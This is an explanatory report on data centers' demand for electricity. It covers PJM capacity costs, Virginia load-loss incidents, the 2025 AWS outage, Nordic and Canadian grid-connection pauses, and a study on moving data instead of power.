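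The capacity price was about $29 per megawatt per day for the year starting in June 2024 and reached the legal cap of about $333 for the year starting in June 2027. For a household that needs 3 kilowatts when the grid is busiest, that is an increase from roughly $3 to $30 a month, if its supplier buys all its capacity at that price. Many Virginia households are partly protected because Dominion owns power plants.

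In its latest capacity auction, in July 2026, PJM secured 138,318 MW for the year starting in June 2028 (PJM, 2026). The price hit the cap again and the reserve shortfall grew (Howland, 2026). Julia Hoos of the consultancy Aurora Energy concluded that the system fails to bring new plants online. The waits for turbines help explain why, since even a very high price can't get a gas plant built by 2028 if its owner hasn't already ordered the turbine.

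PJM's independent market monitor attributed $6.3 billion of the July auction's cost to data centers, as Howland (2026) reported in *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*. Over the last four auctions, the monitor attributed nearly half of the $63.6 billion cost to them. That share equals roughly $450 for each of the region's 66 million residents, although businesses pay part of it.

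Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Full of Cold Air*, mostly blame PJM itself. They work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the industry, and rebuilt the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy. They estimate that errors in the model cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Both explanations can be true, because a badly designed auction can make the same growth in demand more expensive. Even if their estimate is right, it is much less than the sum the monitor attributes to data centers, though the periods differ.

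PJM has since proposed an extra "backstop" auction to fill the gap, along with plans to cut data centers' power use when supplies are short. Around the start of August, it filed the auction plan with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the interstate grid. PJM expects data center demand to grow by as much as 70 GW by 2038. It thinks the plan will work only if states protect households from having to pay for it (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*).

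### July 2024: 1,500 MW disappears

A cluster also exposes the grid to sudden changes. At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, about 1,500 MW of data center load in Northern Virginia disconnected almost at once. NERC's *Incident Review*, from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes the reliability rules for the grid, gives the sequence:

1. A lightning arrester, a device that protects equipment from surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt line and caused a short circuit. Nearby voltage fell to between 25% and 40% of its normal level until safety equipment cut off the line, 42 milliseconds later.
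2. Automatic switches at both ends of the line tried to reconnect it, because many faults clear by themselves. This one was permanent, so each attempt caused another dip. There were six dips in 82 seconds.
3. At each dip, batteries in the data centers took over to protect the servers. Many data centers also had controls that counted the dips. After three within a minute, typically, these controls moved the whole site to backup power until an employee switched it back.
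4. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW left the grid together. Most of it stayed away for hours.

Power plants were now producing more than the grid was using. The grid's frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle, and voltage rose to 7% above normal until operators switched off equipment that supports it. Neither reached a dangerous level, but operators had always planned for the sudden loss of a large power plant, not of so many customers.

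The data centers' equipment worked as intended, and their servers kept running. The problem was that many sites in one area had similar controls and experienced the same dips. Power Magazine points out that a data center's own records show no problem in such an event, which helps explain why the industry was slow to act.

Data centers disconnected together again in February 2025, removing about 1,500 MW of load, and on a much larger scale on July 22, 2026. PJM reported that a mechanical failure took a 230-kilovolt line out of service and 2,970 MW of data centers disconnected. The drop in load raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect. The net loss was about 3,800 MW, nearly 4% of PJM's total load. It was the largest such event PJM has seen. Operators restored the balance within nine minutes.

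The remedy is a rule that data centers must stay connected through brief dips in voltage, as PJM asks of newer wind and solar plants, which once had the same problem. Six days before the July event, FERC had ordered NERC to write enforceable standards for data centers and to submit the first part by December 31, 2026. That part won't set how large a dip a data center must tolerate. PJM expects those requirements in 2027.

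### October 2025: Amazon's Virginia region fails

The best-known failure in Northern Virginia was a fault in the Virginia region of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, that was unrelated to electricity. It lasted about 14 and a half hours on October 19 and 20, 2025. Users lost access to ChatGPT, Snapchat, Disney+, Venmo and many other services, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hours-long AWS outage takes numerous services offline* (2025).

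The cause was an empty entry in the internet's address system (DNS), which turns names into the numerical addresses of machines. The missing entry belonged to DynamoDB, a database that many of Amazon's other services rely on. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the error to two programs that got in each other's way:

1. One program regularly drew up a new list of addresses. Three copies of a second program, in three availability zones, installed the lists.
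2. One copy fell far behind while installing an old list. Meanwhile, another copy installed a newer list and began to delete outdated ones.
3. The slow copy then replaced the new list with its old one. It had checked that its list was up to date, but too long before.
4. The cleanup deleted the old list, which was now the one in use. All the database's addresses vanished, and the software couldn't repair the entry.

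Engineers restored the addresses by hand in under three hours. By then, the system that manages Amazon's physical servers had lost track of many of them, because it stored its records in the same database. So many servers had to register again at once that their requests expired before the system could handle them and had to be queued again. Customers couldn't reliably start new virtual servers until the afternoon, although those already running stayed up.

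Three zones protect customers against a fire or a power cut, but all three depended on the same address list. Location therefore mattered much less than it did in the grid failures. If Amazon had put the zones in three countries and run them with the same software, the outage would have spread to all three. A neighboring data center in Loudoun that used none of Amazon's services would not have been affected.

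The grid failures, by contrast, affected data centers in one area regardless of who owned them, and placing some of the sites on another grid would have reduced the loss. The risk to users has been modest so far because nearly all sites have diesel generators. Most operators told JLARC that they had seen no more than two minor outages per site in two years. A blackout that outlasted the generators' fuel would be much worse and would hit several cloud companies at once.

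Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB data in other Amazon regions could still use those copies, though the copies lagged behind. Spreading data across regions therefore gives partial protection against both kinds of failure. For about an hour and a half, some customers of Amazon's Redshift data service in every region couldn't log in, because the service checked their credentials in Virginia. Amazon also switched off the faulty address software worldwide until it could fix it, since the same error could have occurred elsewhere. To protect against a flaw like that, a customer needs a second provider or a system it runs itself. A country that builds a data center at home and has a foreign cloud company run it may still depend on software in Virginia.

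### Bans, pauses and the industry's reply

About a third of Virginia's data centers are near homes, and some neighbors say the constant low hum affects their well-being. The hum rarely breaks noise rules, which cities wrote with loud parties in mind, and the maximum fine is $500.

New York became the first state to pause data center construction on July 14, 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul ordered a one-year halt to state environmental permits for data centers of 50 MW or more while officials study their effects. The order applies to permit applications that were still incomplete, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers*. As of May, requests for nearly 12 GW of data centers were waiting in the state's connection queue, according to Linklaters. Some lawmakers want stricter rules, and a bill containing them was on its way to Hochul's desk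 in early December, according to Dalban's (2026) *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*.

Most pauses on data center construction are local. By August, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to stop new construction (Aton, 2026, *Coming to a county near you*). On November 3, voters chose to limit data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, none of them in Virginia. The measures that passed included five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). Voters' concerns included electricity costs and local control (Betz, 2026, *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*). The results don't measure national opinion, since such measures mostly reach the ballot where a project has already caused a dispute.

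State legislatures have also become less supportive of the industry. Bernard (2026), who tracks data center bills for an environmental justice group, found in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* that 11% of recent bills offered new or larger incentives, compared with 32% of those he reviewed a year earlier.

The industry responds that data centers bring jobs and tax revenue, and JLARC's figures partly support this. Data centers bring Virginia about 74,000 jobs and $9.1 billion of economic output a year, counting suppliers and workers' spending. But 59,000 of those jobs come from construction and last only while companies keep building. As many as 1,500 people work on a building at the peak of construction, and about 50 work there afterward. A distribution center of the same size might employ nearly 400.

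The tax argument for data centers is stronger for counties than for the state. Counties collect property tax on the buildings and the equipment inside them. In five Virginia localities with established markets, data centers supplied from less than 1% to 31% of local revenue. The state gave up $928 million in sales tax, or about $12,500 for each of the 74,000 jobs. It would not have collected all of that money without the exemption, because some companies would have built in another state. A county can gain from approving a data center while households across the region pay for the power plants and lines the data center needs.

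A moratorium doesn't correct that imbalance. In *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, Nicol Turner Lee and Darrell West of the Brookings Institution call for holding the companies accountable. A pause in one county may only send a project to the next. As land and permits became harder to get in Northern Virginia, developers moved south along I-95, and by September 2024 seven Virginia localities had approved or were considering their first data center.

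## The Nordic countries and Canada: cheap northern electricity and limited power lines

Developers in Northern Virginia wait years for lines that can bring in more electricity, while northern Sweden and Norway lack enough lines to carry electricity out. Power plants there can produce more than local people and factories use, and the lines to the south can't carry all of the surplus, so electricity is cheap. A data center there can buy power that would otherwise go unsold. But the surplus is limited, and in 2026 the grid operators of Denmark, Norway and Sweden each paused new connections or approvals for large customers.

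### Why northern power is cheap

Most of Sweden's big hydroelectric dams are in the north, along with many newer wind farms, but about nine in ten Swedes live in the southern half of the country. Hydropower has no fuel cost, but a reservoir's owner can hold water back and sell the electricity later, so the price they accept today depends on the price they expect later. When the reservoirs are high and the power lines south are often full, the owner expects low prices later too, and so sells cheaply.

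Southern Norway has plenty of hydropower too, but undersea cables connect it to Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands and Britain. Dam owners can sell abroad when foreign prices are high, so local customers have to match those prices. A site near a dam therefore gets cheap power only if the dam's owner has trouble selling it elsewhere.

Sweden and Norway divide their electricity markets into price zones, areas within which the wholesale price is the same. Sweden has had four since 2011, numbered from north to south: SE1 around Luleå, SE2 around Sundsvall, SE3 around Stockholm and SE4 around Malmö. Norway has five. Producers and buyers submit bids a day ahead, and a computer program matches them and schedules power to flow from cheaper zones to more expensive ones until the prices are equal or the lines between the zones are full. When the lines from north to south are full, northern producers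 compete for local customers and their price falls, while the south has to run costlier plants or import power.

In 2024 the wholesale price averaged roughly €25 per megawatt-hour in SE1 and SE2, €36 in SE3 and €50 in SE4. A data center with an IT load of 100 MW and a PUE of 1.10 would have paid about €24 million less for electricity that year in Luleå (SE1) than in Malmö (SE4), before taxes and grid fees. Cheap northern electricity can therefore save far more than cold weather, since the PUE gap between Google's sites in Hamina and Singapore would be worth at most $2.6 million a year for a data center of that size.

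The grid operator also earns money from the price gap. Suppose a 1,000 MW line runs full for an hour from a northern zone at €25 per MWh to a southern zone at €50. Southern buyers pay €50,000, northern producers receive €25,000, and the operator keeps the difference, known as congestion income. Sweden's climate and industry ministry, Klimat- och näringslivsdepartementet (2026), put the country's congestion income for 2025 at 30.5 billion kronor. About three quarters of it, 22.6 billion kronor or roughly €2 billion, came from bottlenecks inside Sweden.

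The discount on northern electricity may not last as long as the data centers built to use it. New power lines to the south would shrink the discount, and redrawing the price zones could too. In May 2026, the Swedish government widened a study of whether to redraw the zones (Regeringen, *Ändring av uppdraget till Affärsverket svenska kraftnät*, 2026). Svenska kraftnät, the state-owned grid operator, must now also report on lasting congestion. The same month, the government paused Konti-Skan Connect, a planned link to Denmark, while it argued with other EU countries over how Sweden may spend its congestion income.

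### How far the surplus goes

New customers can use up the discount as well. Suppose the plants in a northern zone can produce 12,000 MW, local customers use 4,000 MW, and the lines south can carry 7,000 MW. That leaves 1,000 MW with nowhere to go. As data centers arrive, the numbers change like this:

| New data centers | Total use in the north | Sent south | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 MW | 4,000 MW | 7,000 MW | 1,000 MW |
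| 500 MW | 4,500 MW | 7,000 MW | 500 MW |
| 1,000 MW | 5,000 MW | 7,000 MW | 0 MW |
| 2,000 MW | 6,000 MW | 6,000 MW | 0 MW |

The first 1,000 MW of data centers don't raise costs in the south, because they use power that the lines couldn't carry. Each additional megawatt they use reduces the power sent south by a megawatt, which the south has to replace with power from a more expensive plant or imports. The lines are also no longer full, so the northern price rises toward the southern one.

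The actual surplus of electricity also changes with the weather. It is largest when the snow melts or the wind blows hard, while servers need nearly the same power all year. Reservoirs can store some spring water for winter, but a dry year can eliminate much of the surplus.

Central Norway seems to be near that limit. In *Data Centers Want the Power Europe Needs to Cut Emissions*, Teige (2026) reports that data centers account for 1,646 of the 2,792 MW requested by projects waiting for a connection there. The other projects include fish farms and battery factories. Statnett, Norway's state-owned grid operator, found that upgrading the grid would not make room for every project that is ready to go ahead. It warned that rising demand without new local power plants would push up prices and could leave the region short of electricity in a dry year.

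### Narvik and Jokkmokk

The best-known project in the far north is at Kvandal, outside the Norwegian port of Narvik, in the country's northernmost electricity price zone. OpenAI, the British cloud company Nscale and the Norwegian investment company Aker announced it in July 2025 as "Stargate Norway". They planned 230 MW at first, possibly 290 MW more, and 100,000 Nvidia GPUs by the end of 2026. Two months later Microsoft agreed to rent capacity at Narvik for about $6.2 billion over five years.

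At full load, 230 MW comes to about 2 TWh a year. That much electricity costs €50 million at €25 per megawatt-hour and €100 million at the Malmö price. Microsoft's rent averages more than $1.2 billion a year, so even the higher electricity bill would be less than a tenth of the rent. For a customer like this, the discount is small, and a site that can supply hundreds of megawatts soon is worth more.

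Smaller developers have also moved into Sweden for the same reasons. One of them, Fossefall, has signed a grid agreement for 65 MW in Jokkmokk, a municipality in Swedish Lapland on the heavily dammed Lule River. According to Evertiq's *Fossefall tecknar nätanslutningsavtal för AI-fabrik i Jokkmokk* (2026), the agreement leaves room for another 135 MW, and construction should start in the second quarter of 2027. About three weeks after that report, Sweden stopped approving large new users.

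### Sweden: no decisions until June 2027

On December 3, 2026, Svenska kraftnät announced that until June 30, 2027, it would make no new connection decisions for customers that need 50 MW or more. Applications from data centers had grown so quickly that approving all of them would add nearly 8,000 MW of demand, as much as five or six medium-sized nuclear reactors produce, according to Land's *Svenska kraftnät pausar nya datacenter för att rädda elnätet*. The operator's director general, Maja Lundbäck, said that more large users could push up prices and imports at the expense of existing households and companies. The operator said in its press release that it would use the pause to make sure demand grows in step with new power plants and lines.

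*Who gets paid while Sweden holds 2,750 MW?* (Second Order by TKN, 2026), from an unsigned newsletter, is the most detailed account of the pause. Customers with signed agreements or reserved capacity keep them, and applicants keep their place in the queue. About 2,750 MW of requests are on hold now, and another 6,900 MW could come up for a decision before the pause ends. A large user that brings a matching amount of new generation to the same area still has a very good chance of a connection, but the operator must study the combined project first.

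A freeze on power approvals has put Google's first data center in Sweden at risk, according to Udinmwen's *Google's first Swedish data center at risk as power approvals frozen* (2026). Google wants to build the center, which would be one of Europe's largest, in the north of the country. Local politicians were delighted, but people elsewhere in Sweden worried about its electricity use and Google's influence, according to Tageblatt's *Wird Schweden zur digitalen Google-Kolonie?* (2026). Google could go ahead if it has a signed agreement, but it has to wait if its request still needs a final decision.

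*Efter stoppade anodfabriken* (Nohrstedt, 2026) describes a site outside Timrå, near Sundsvall, where a Chinese company planned to build a battery anode factory but never did. The landowner now hopes that Google will use the electricity for a data center instead. The head of the industrial park said they "feel the knife at our throat". Refusing the data center could leave the site empty.

Michelle Tun von Gyllenpalm, an energy policy expert at the business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, wrote that the pause may be necessary for a stable process but sends a harmful signal to investors (Svenskt Näringsliv's *Ytterst viktigt med tydlighet när Svenska Kraftnät pausar elanslutningar*). In April, Svenska kraftnät had delivered *Se över anslutningsprocessen till elsystemet och tillträdet till elmarknaden*, a report on improving the connection process that the government had ordered to strengthen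 Swedish industry. The pause came eight months later and stopped the process for everyone above 50 MW, including factories.

### Norway: from "no licenses" to a pause

Norway changed course within eleven weeks. In late August 2026 the digital minister rejected a licensing system for data centers, arguing that it would add bureaucracy and weaken investment, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Danmark, Nederland, Irland og Finland stiller strengere krav til datasentre enn Norge* (2026). By early November, two proposals for a pause were on the table, as Pedersen (2026), in *Nordic countries are rethinking how data centres get power*, reported:

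- The Socialist Left Party wanted to stop the construction of new data centers until Norway has national rules, except for those that perform essential functions. Its model was a five-year restriction on new shopping centers from 1999.
- Tekna, an association of technology and science professionals, wanted to suspend new allocations of electricity to data centers. It also wanted to replace the first-come, first-served queue with an assessment of each project's public value.

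The proposed building ban would stop a company that already has power, while the proposed pause in allocating power would let it build. Tekna's president, Elisabet Haugsbø, feared that companies would claim the available capacity before the government had finished its policy.

Neither proposal had passed by November 4, but five days later Statnett paused new reservations of grid capacity for data centers until August 1, 2027, at the latest. That is close to what Tekna had asked for. The pause also covers pending applications to connect directly to the 420-kilovolt grid, according to Enerdata's *Statnett pauses new grid capacity for data centres in Norway* (2026).

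Statnett's reasons were partly technical. Data centers can change their power use quickly, often under software control, and they react strongly to disturbances on the grid. These traits made 1,500 MW of demand drop off the grid at once in Virginia. Evertiq's *Norge stoppar ytterligare datacenter från att ansluta till elnätet* (2026) explains that Statnett will use the time to write requirements on how data centers must behave during a fault and how fast they may change their load. Norway's energy regulator has to approve these requirements. Data centers with approved technical designs can still connect, and Statnett may accept some small projects and some that are almost ready to start.

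The size of the queue explains the urgency. *Regjeringen vil satse på «samfunnsnyttige» datasentre* (Tveitdal, 2026) lists the Norwegian figures in the table, which come from Statnett and cover only data centers. The Swedish figures come from Second Order by TKN and cover large new users of every kind.

| | Norway, data centers | Sweden, all large new users |
|---|---|---|
| Connected and running | 800 MW | no figure |
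| Capacity reserved or granted | 4,200 MW | 7,150 MW |
| Requests in the queue | 9,100 MW | 26,700 MW |
| Informal inquiries | 18,000 MW | no figure |
| Highest use in the whole country | just over 25,000 MW | about 25,000 MW |

Norwegian requests and inquiries add up to more power than the whole country draws at its peak, but not all of them will become data centers. A developer can ask for capacity in several places and build in one, and a reservation doesn't commit anyone to building. In September, Google had secured 480 MW in Norway, more than a tenth of all the reserved capacity in the table, but stressed that it had not decided to build (Mehammer, 2026, *Google sikrer seg 480 MW til datasenter*).

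Forecasts of data center demand are much lower than the capacity in the grid queue. The consultancy EY expects data centers to use about 9% of Norway's electricity by 2035, over 8% of Sweden's and about 13% of Denmark's, according to Evertiq's *Ny EY-rapport* (2026). Nine percent of Norway's present use is about 12 or 13 TWh a year. That equals a constant load of roughly 1,400 MW, less than a third of the 5,000 MW that Norwegian data centers already have connected or reserved.

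Pedersen cites figures that the newspaper Klassekampen obtained from Statnett, which suggest that the planned data centers would use the equivalent of 60% of Norway's electricity surplus if companies built all of them. Norway's net exports were about 18 TWh in 2024, and 60% of that is 11 TWh. But the 4,200 MW of reserved capacity alone would use 37 TWh a year at full load. The 60% figure therefore probably covers fewer projects or assumes that they use only part of their capacity, so it is not the worst case.

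On the day of Statnett's announcement, the government said it wanted to prioritize "socially useful" data centers and might introduce licenses after all. It is also considering making developers help pay for new power plants. The new digital minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, said that data centers that run health records or the tax system are useful and those that mine cryptocurrency are not, but admitted that it was hard to draw the line between them. The government plans to present its answer in the fall of 2027.

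Haakon Bryhni, a veteran of Norway's IT business, called an eight-month pause "an eternity in the AI industry" in Sævold (2026), *Forvirret av datasenter-frysen?*. He has a point, given how fast the largest AI data centers are growing. But developers who already hold reservations gain from the pause, because for now nobody new can compete with them for power.

### Denmark and Finland

Denmark ran short of grid capacity first. In March 2026 the state-owned grid operator, Energinet, paused new connections for three months because the grid was close to full, according to doi.dk's *Energinets pauses new connections to the electricity grid* (2026). The grid companies had wanted time to count the requests and agree on objective criteria for ranking them, according to the Danish Energy Agency's *Mulighed for midlertidigt at sætte nettilslutninger i bero*.

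Denmark's parliament then passed a law that allows such a ranking, and the country began to apply it in November. Where the grid is full, households, heat pumps and critical services go ahead of most commercial data centers, Teige reports. The law also defines which data centers count as socially useful, and Norway's government is considering a similar definition. Even with such a ranking, a data center can still connect quickly where the grid has spare capacity.

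Finland has one electricity price for the whole country, so developers there get no discount for building in the north. Finnish data centers use 2–3% of the country's electricity. The research institute VTT estimates, in a study published by the Finnish Data Center Association, that the share could rise to 12–19%. That would be well above the 5% mark that the IDCA associates with public opposition. Norway may be near that mark already, since its 800 MW of connected data centers would use about 5% of the country's electricity at full load.

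### Quebec and Alberta

Quebec gets nearly all its electricity from hydropower, much of it from dams far north of its cities. The province has no price zones, and its state-owned utility, Hydro-Québec, sells power at low regulated rates throughout the province. At those rates, buyers want more power than is available, and the price can't rise to reduce demand, so the government has to choose among them. Since 2023, Quebec's energy minister has decided which projects of 5 MW or more may connect, based on their economic benefits and contribution to cutting emissions. In the first round, in November 2023, the government divided 956 MW among 11 projects.

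Alberta generates most of its electricity from natural gas, so its problem is how much new demand the system can handle without becoming unreliable. By June 2025, data center developers had asked for more than 16,000 MW, while the province's peak demand is about 12,000 MW. The grid operator, AESO, responded by limiting new large connections to a total of 1,200 MW through 2028. The province encourages developers who want more to build their own power plants, which can burn Alberta's plentiful gas. A developer in northern Sweden who wanted to do the same would probably have to build wind farms, which take years to get permits and don't run all the time.

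Quebec officials judge each project by its purpose. Under Alberta's cap, officials don't have to make that judgment, but a steel mill also gets no priority over a server hall. Norway seems to be moving toward Quebec's approach, and the exception in Sweden's pause resembles Alberta's.

### Servers or factories

Pedersen reports that the Finnish bank OP Pohjola surveyed 141 senior executives at 124 large companies. More than 80% wanted energy policy to treat data centers and traditional industry equally, even though 84% expected competition for electricity to increase. They were split on subsidies, with 40% in favor of ending public support for foreign-owned projects and 39% against. The survey measured executives' opinions, not the effect of data centers on electricity prices.

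The case for equal treatment is that officials are poor at predicting which projects will succeed. Timrå's anode factory would have ranked high on almost any list of useful projects, but it was never built. "Socially useful" is also hard to define, as Micaelsen found, and most large data centers do a mixture of things. The same hall may handle hospital records in the morning and train an advertising model at night.

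The objection is that data centers have more choice of location than factories do. A plant that burns fossil fuel in Sarpsborg, in southeastern Norway, can switch to electricity only if enough power is available there, while a company that trains AI models can go almost anywhere. A developer has proposed a 300 MW data center on the edge of town. Borregaard, which runs an industrial plant in Sarpsborg, asked how much power would be left for existing industry, and neighboring Fredrikstad asked what would happen to factories that want to electrify. The planning program that the municipal executive approved in September will give only an overview of the effect on the power system, not detailed studies of the grid, the region's power balance or electricity prices. The town may therefore have to decide on the project before these questions are answered.

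Norway's main parties, Labour, the Conservatives and the Centre Party, agreed in a parliamentary committee report on December 3 that a licensing system should keep data centers from crowding out existing industry. Their case is stronger because data centers create relatively few jobs once they are running and foreign companies own about 90% of Norway's capacity, according to a Norwegian report that Bloomberg cited.

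How much a country's spare megawatt-hour of clean electricity cuts emissions depends on how it is used. A heat pump can turn it into about 3 MWh of heat and replace gas boilers that would have emitted roughly 0.7 tons of carbon dioxide. An electric boiler in a factory makes only about 1 MWh of heat and saves about 0.2 tons. A data center that uses the electricity instead of running on a gas-fired power plant in another country saves about 0.4 tons. Denmark's decision to put heat pumps first therefore makes sense on emissions alone. Putting every factory ahead of data centers might not, unless the data center would never have been built elsewhere.

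How much electricity data centers will use depends on how many of the planned ones get built. In December 2026 Investigate Europe, a team of journalists, and its partners mapped about 2,100 operating data centers and 800 proposals in 32 European countries. They estimated that electricity use would rise from 77 TWh a year to 733 TWh if companies built everything and ran it at the assumed levels. Røise (2026), in *Datasentrene sluker mer strøm enn hele Norden produserer*, compared that with the Nordic region's electricity output and wrote that data centers were taking power meant for cutting emissions. The 733 TWh is an upper limit, since many proposals never get built, as the Norwegian queue shows. The European Commission expects 114 TWh in 2030 for the EU alone.

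Meter readings from Ireland's national statistics office show that data centers used 23% of the country's metered electricity in 2025, nearly three times the share in the IDCA's survey. Their use grew by 0.69 TWh that year, about seven tenths of the roughly 1 TWh increase in wind and solar output. That left little new clean power to replace gas elsewhere in the economy.

Ireland's regulator now requires new data centers under its connection policy to get at least 80% of their yearly electricity from additional Irish renewable projects within six years of connecting. With a rule like this, regulators don't have to decide whether data centers or factories should get electricity first, since each data center has to add roughly as much as it uses. But a data center can use electricity for up to six years before replacing it, and wind farms produce little on a calm winter evening, whatever their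 yearly total. Sweden's exception is stricter about location and requires the new generation to be in the same area as the data center. A wind farm north of the bottleneck would do little for a data center in Malmö.

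## Moving data instead of electricity: a global siting study

Utilities can build power lines to carry spare electricity from the north to data centers in cities, or companies can build the data centers near the power plants and send requests and replies over fiber. In October 2026, Qu and colleagues modeled what would happen if companies around the world moved data instead of electricity wherever the grid is full. They concluded that almost every delayed data center could open by 2030, at lower cost and with lower emissions. One reason the idea is appealing is that electricity is expensive to move.

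### One gigawatt over 1,000 kilometers

The power that a line loses as heat grows with the square of the current. Doubling the voltage halves the current needed to carry the same power, which cuts the loss to a quarter, so long lines run at very high voltages. In an example from Iowa State University's course slides, *Discussion of Legacy, 765 kV and HVDC Bulk Transmission* (2025), sending 5,000 MW over 100 miles (161 km) loses 81 MW on twelve 345-kilovolt circuits and 46 MW on two 765-kilovolt circuits.

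Most of the grid uses alternating current (AC), which reverses direction 50 or 60 times a second. The longer an AC line is and the more power it carries, the further its two ends drift out of step, so operators have to limit the load on long lines. Direct current (DC) doesn't have this problem and needs less metal per kilometer, but it requires an expensive converter station at each end. The slides put the distance at which DC becomes cheaper at 250 to 400 miles, or roughly 400 to 640 km. For a 1,000 km line, their costs in 2023 dollars work out as follows:

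| | 765 kV AC line | 3,000 MW DC line |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment at the two ends | $63 million | $1,658 million |
| Line, per kilometer | $3.1 million | $1.7 million |
| Total for 1,000 km | $3.2 billion | $3.3 billion |
| Safe load at that length | well under 3,000 MW | 3,000 MW |
| Typical loss over 1,000 km | 6–7% | 3.5%, plus the converters |

Suppose a data center hub needs another 1 GW from 1,000 km away. If it shares a DC line with other customers and pays for a third of it, the cost is about $1.1 billion. A line for the hub alone could use smaller converters, which cost about $550 million per gigawatt, but it would still need towers and land for the whole distance, which could bring the total to about $2.2 billion. At full load, the line would lose about 35 MW, or 307 GWh a year, worth $23 million at 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour.

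Mott MacDonald's *A Comparison of Electricity Transmission Technologies* (2025), a British engineering study, includes maintenance and lost energy over the life of the line in its costs. It gives £1,680 per megawatt per kilometer for a large overhead DC line 700 km long, or about £1.7 billion for the same example. Its figure for a 765-kilovolt AC line is £880, which makes AC cheaper at this distance, while the American slides show DC as cheaper. The sources probably differ because they make different assumptions about how much power a long AC line can safely carry.

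Real projects can cost much more. The Champlain Hudson Power Express, which carries hydropower from Quebec to New York City, cost $6 billion, according to Utility Dive. It is 339 miles (546 km) long and carries 1,250 MW, according to the American Public Power Association. At that rate, 1 GW over 1,000 km would cost almost $9 billion. The line runs entirely underground or underwater, which is expensive but avoids many of the disputes that towers cause. An older review by the EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency, found that the cost of DC projects ranged from $1.17 million to $8.62 million per mile, so any single figure is a rough guide.

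The wait for a new power line is often a bigger problem than the price. Permits and construction take four to eight years, so a line started now would open between late 2030 and 2034, too late for most data centers planned for 2030. The wait is longer in Britain, where the government's Electricity Networks Commissioner, quoted in Mott MacDonald's report, expected a major line to take 12 to 14 years from the decision that it is needed.

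When the Champlain Hudson line got its last approval, Hydro-Québec expected construction to begin in summer 2022 and the line to open in 2025. It entered commercial service on May 13, 2026, according to S&P Global (2026). Even with every permit in hand, it took nearly four years. Prices and waiting times for transformers and cables also almost doubled in four years, according to the IEA's *Rising component prices and supply chain pressures*.

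### The same gigawatt by fiber

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* estimates that laying fiber underground costs about $53,000 per kilometer, plus $6,700 per kilometer for a 120-pair cable and its casing. A 1,000 km route would cost about $60 million, or about a twentieth of the cost of a one-third share in the DC line. Developers can often avoid this expense by renting existing fiber.

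Text replies need very little network capacity. Suppose a 500-word answer takes up 3 kilobytes and uses 0.3 watt-hours of electricity to produce. A data center with 1 GW of servers could then write about 930,000 answers a second, and sending them all would take 22 gigabits a second. One pair of fibers in Epoch AI's design carries about 51,000 gigabits a second, so the traffic would fit on that pair even if prompts and attached documents made it a hundred times larger.

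Sending data also uses little energy. Qu and colleagues assume 0.06 kilowatt-hours per gigabyte, so the network would need about 0.6 MW to carry the answers, while the DC line loses 35 MW. Moving a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of training data would take 60 MWh, which the servers use in under four minutes.

Other kinds of computing send more data. Splitting one training run across distant sites is an extreme case, because the sites have to exchange their partial results every few seconds. Epoch AI's example needs 6 million gigabits a second between neighboring sites, so its cable has 120 pairs of fibers.

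### How the study places data centers

Qu and colleagues started from a database of 12,445 existing data center clusters and worked in three steps:

1. They estimated the cost of building a data center in each of more than 4,000 regions, usually states or provinces. The estimate covers the building, cooling and electrical equipment, with adjustments for local power, water, fiber and land. It has one version for a site on the public grid and another for a site with its own power plant.
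2. They projected how much capacity each place would want by 2030 and checked how much of it the grid could connect. For 24 major data center countries they mapped the high-voltage network from open data, with more than 240,000 lines worldwide. Every other country is a single point on the map.
3. They had an optimization program choose where to put the new capacity. The program minimizes yearly costs plus a penalty for every unit of capacity left without power, hour by hour, within limits on electricity, water, land and latency.

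The study repeats this analysis for 36 scenarios, which combine four IEA forecasts of data center growth, from "Headwinds" (slow) to "Lift-Off" (fast), with nine climate policy paths, from no new policy to limiting warming to 1.5 °C. Its construction costs differ from published estimates for 51 markets by an average of 11.5%. That is small next to the reported savings, so errors in local building costs are unlikely to explain the result.

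The study's cost estimates support moving data instead of electricity. On a site connected to the grid, poor fiber connections add at most about $0.18 per watt of IT load, mainly in western Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. Limited grid capacity adds as much as $1.13 per watt in North America.

The main result is that moving data centers elsewhere could let more than 95% of the capacity stuck in connection queues run in 2030. The IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025) had estimated that grid limits could delay about 20% of the capacity planned by then. Qu and colleagues found that 10–15% of the world's capacity would still be delayed after countries built the lines and on-site power plants they could. Moving that capacity elsewhere would reduce the delayed amount from 10–15 GW to less than 1 GW for every 100 GW of data centers.

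Nearly 90% of the capacity that moves comes from the United States and Europe. In the slow-growth scenario, the United States accounts for 45%, followed by the United Kingdom with 14% and France with 9%. Canada receives 47% of the total, Norway 18%, Sweden 5% and Finland 4%. Canada's advantages are hydropower, a cold climate and cheap land.

With faster growth, the best places fill up. Canada's share falls to 29%, and more than 40% of Europe's relocated capacity goes to the Middle East, largely the Arabian Peninsula. This matches what has happened in Scandinavia, where a surplus of cheap power attracts customers until it runs out.

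### What each saving is measured against

The study's savings use different baselines. The 44–47% saving on construction is relative to building in a crowded hub with an on-site power plant. In the slow-growth scenario, the average cost falls from $17.7 to $9.6 per watt of IT load, partly because many of the new sites can use the public grid instead of their own plants. A developer who can get a grid connection in the hub would save much less by moving.

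On-site generation is nevertheless a realistic comparison for some projects. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* describes many developers, mostly in the United States, who plan to run data centers on their own gas plants because grid connections are slow. Many of these projects are at an early stage.

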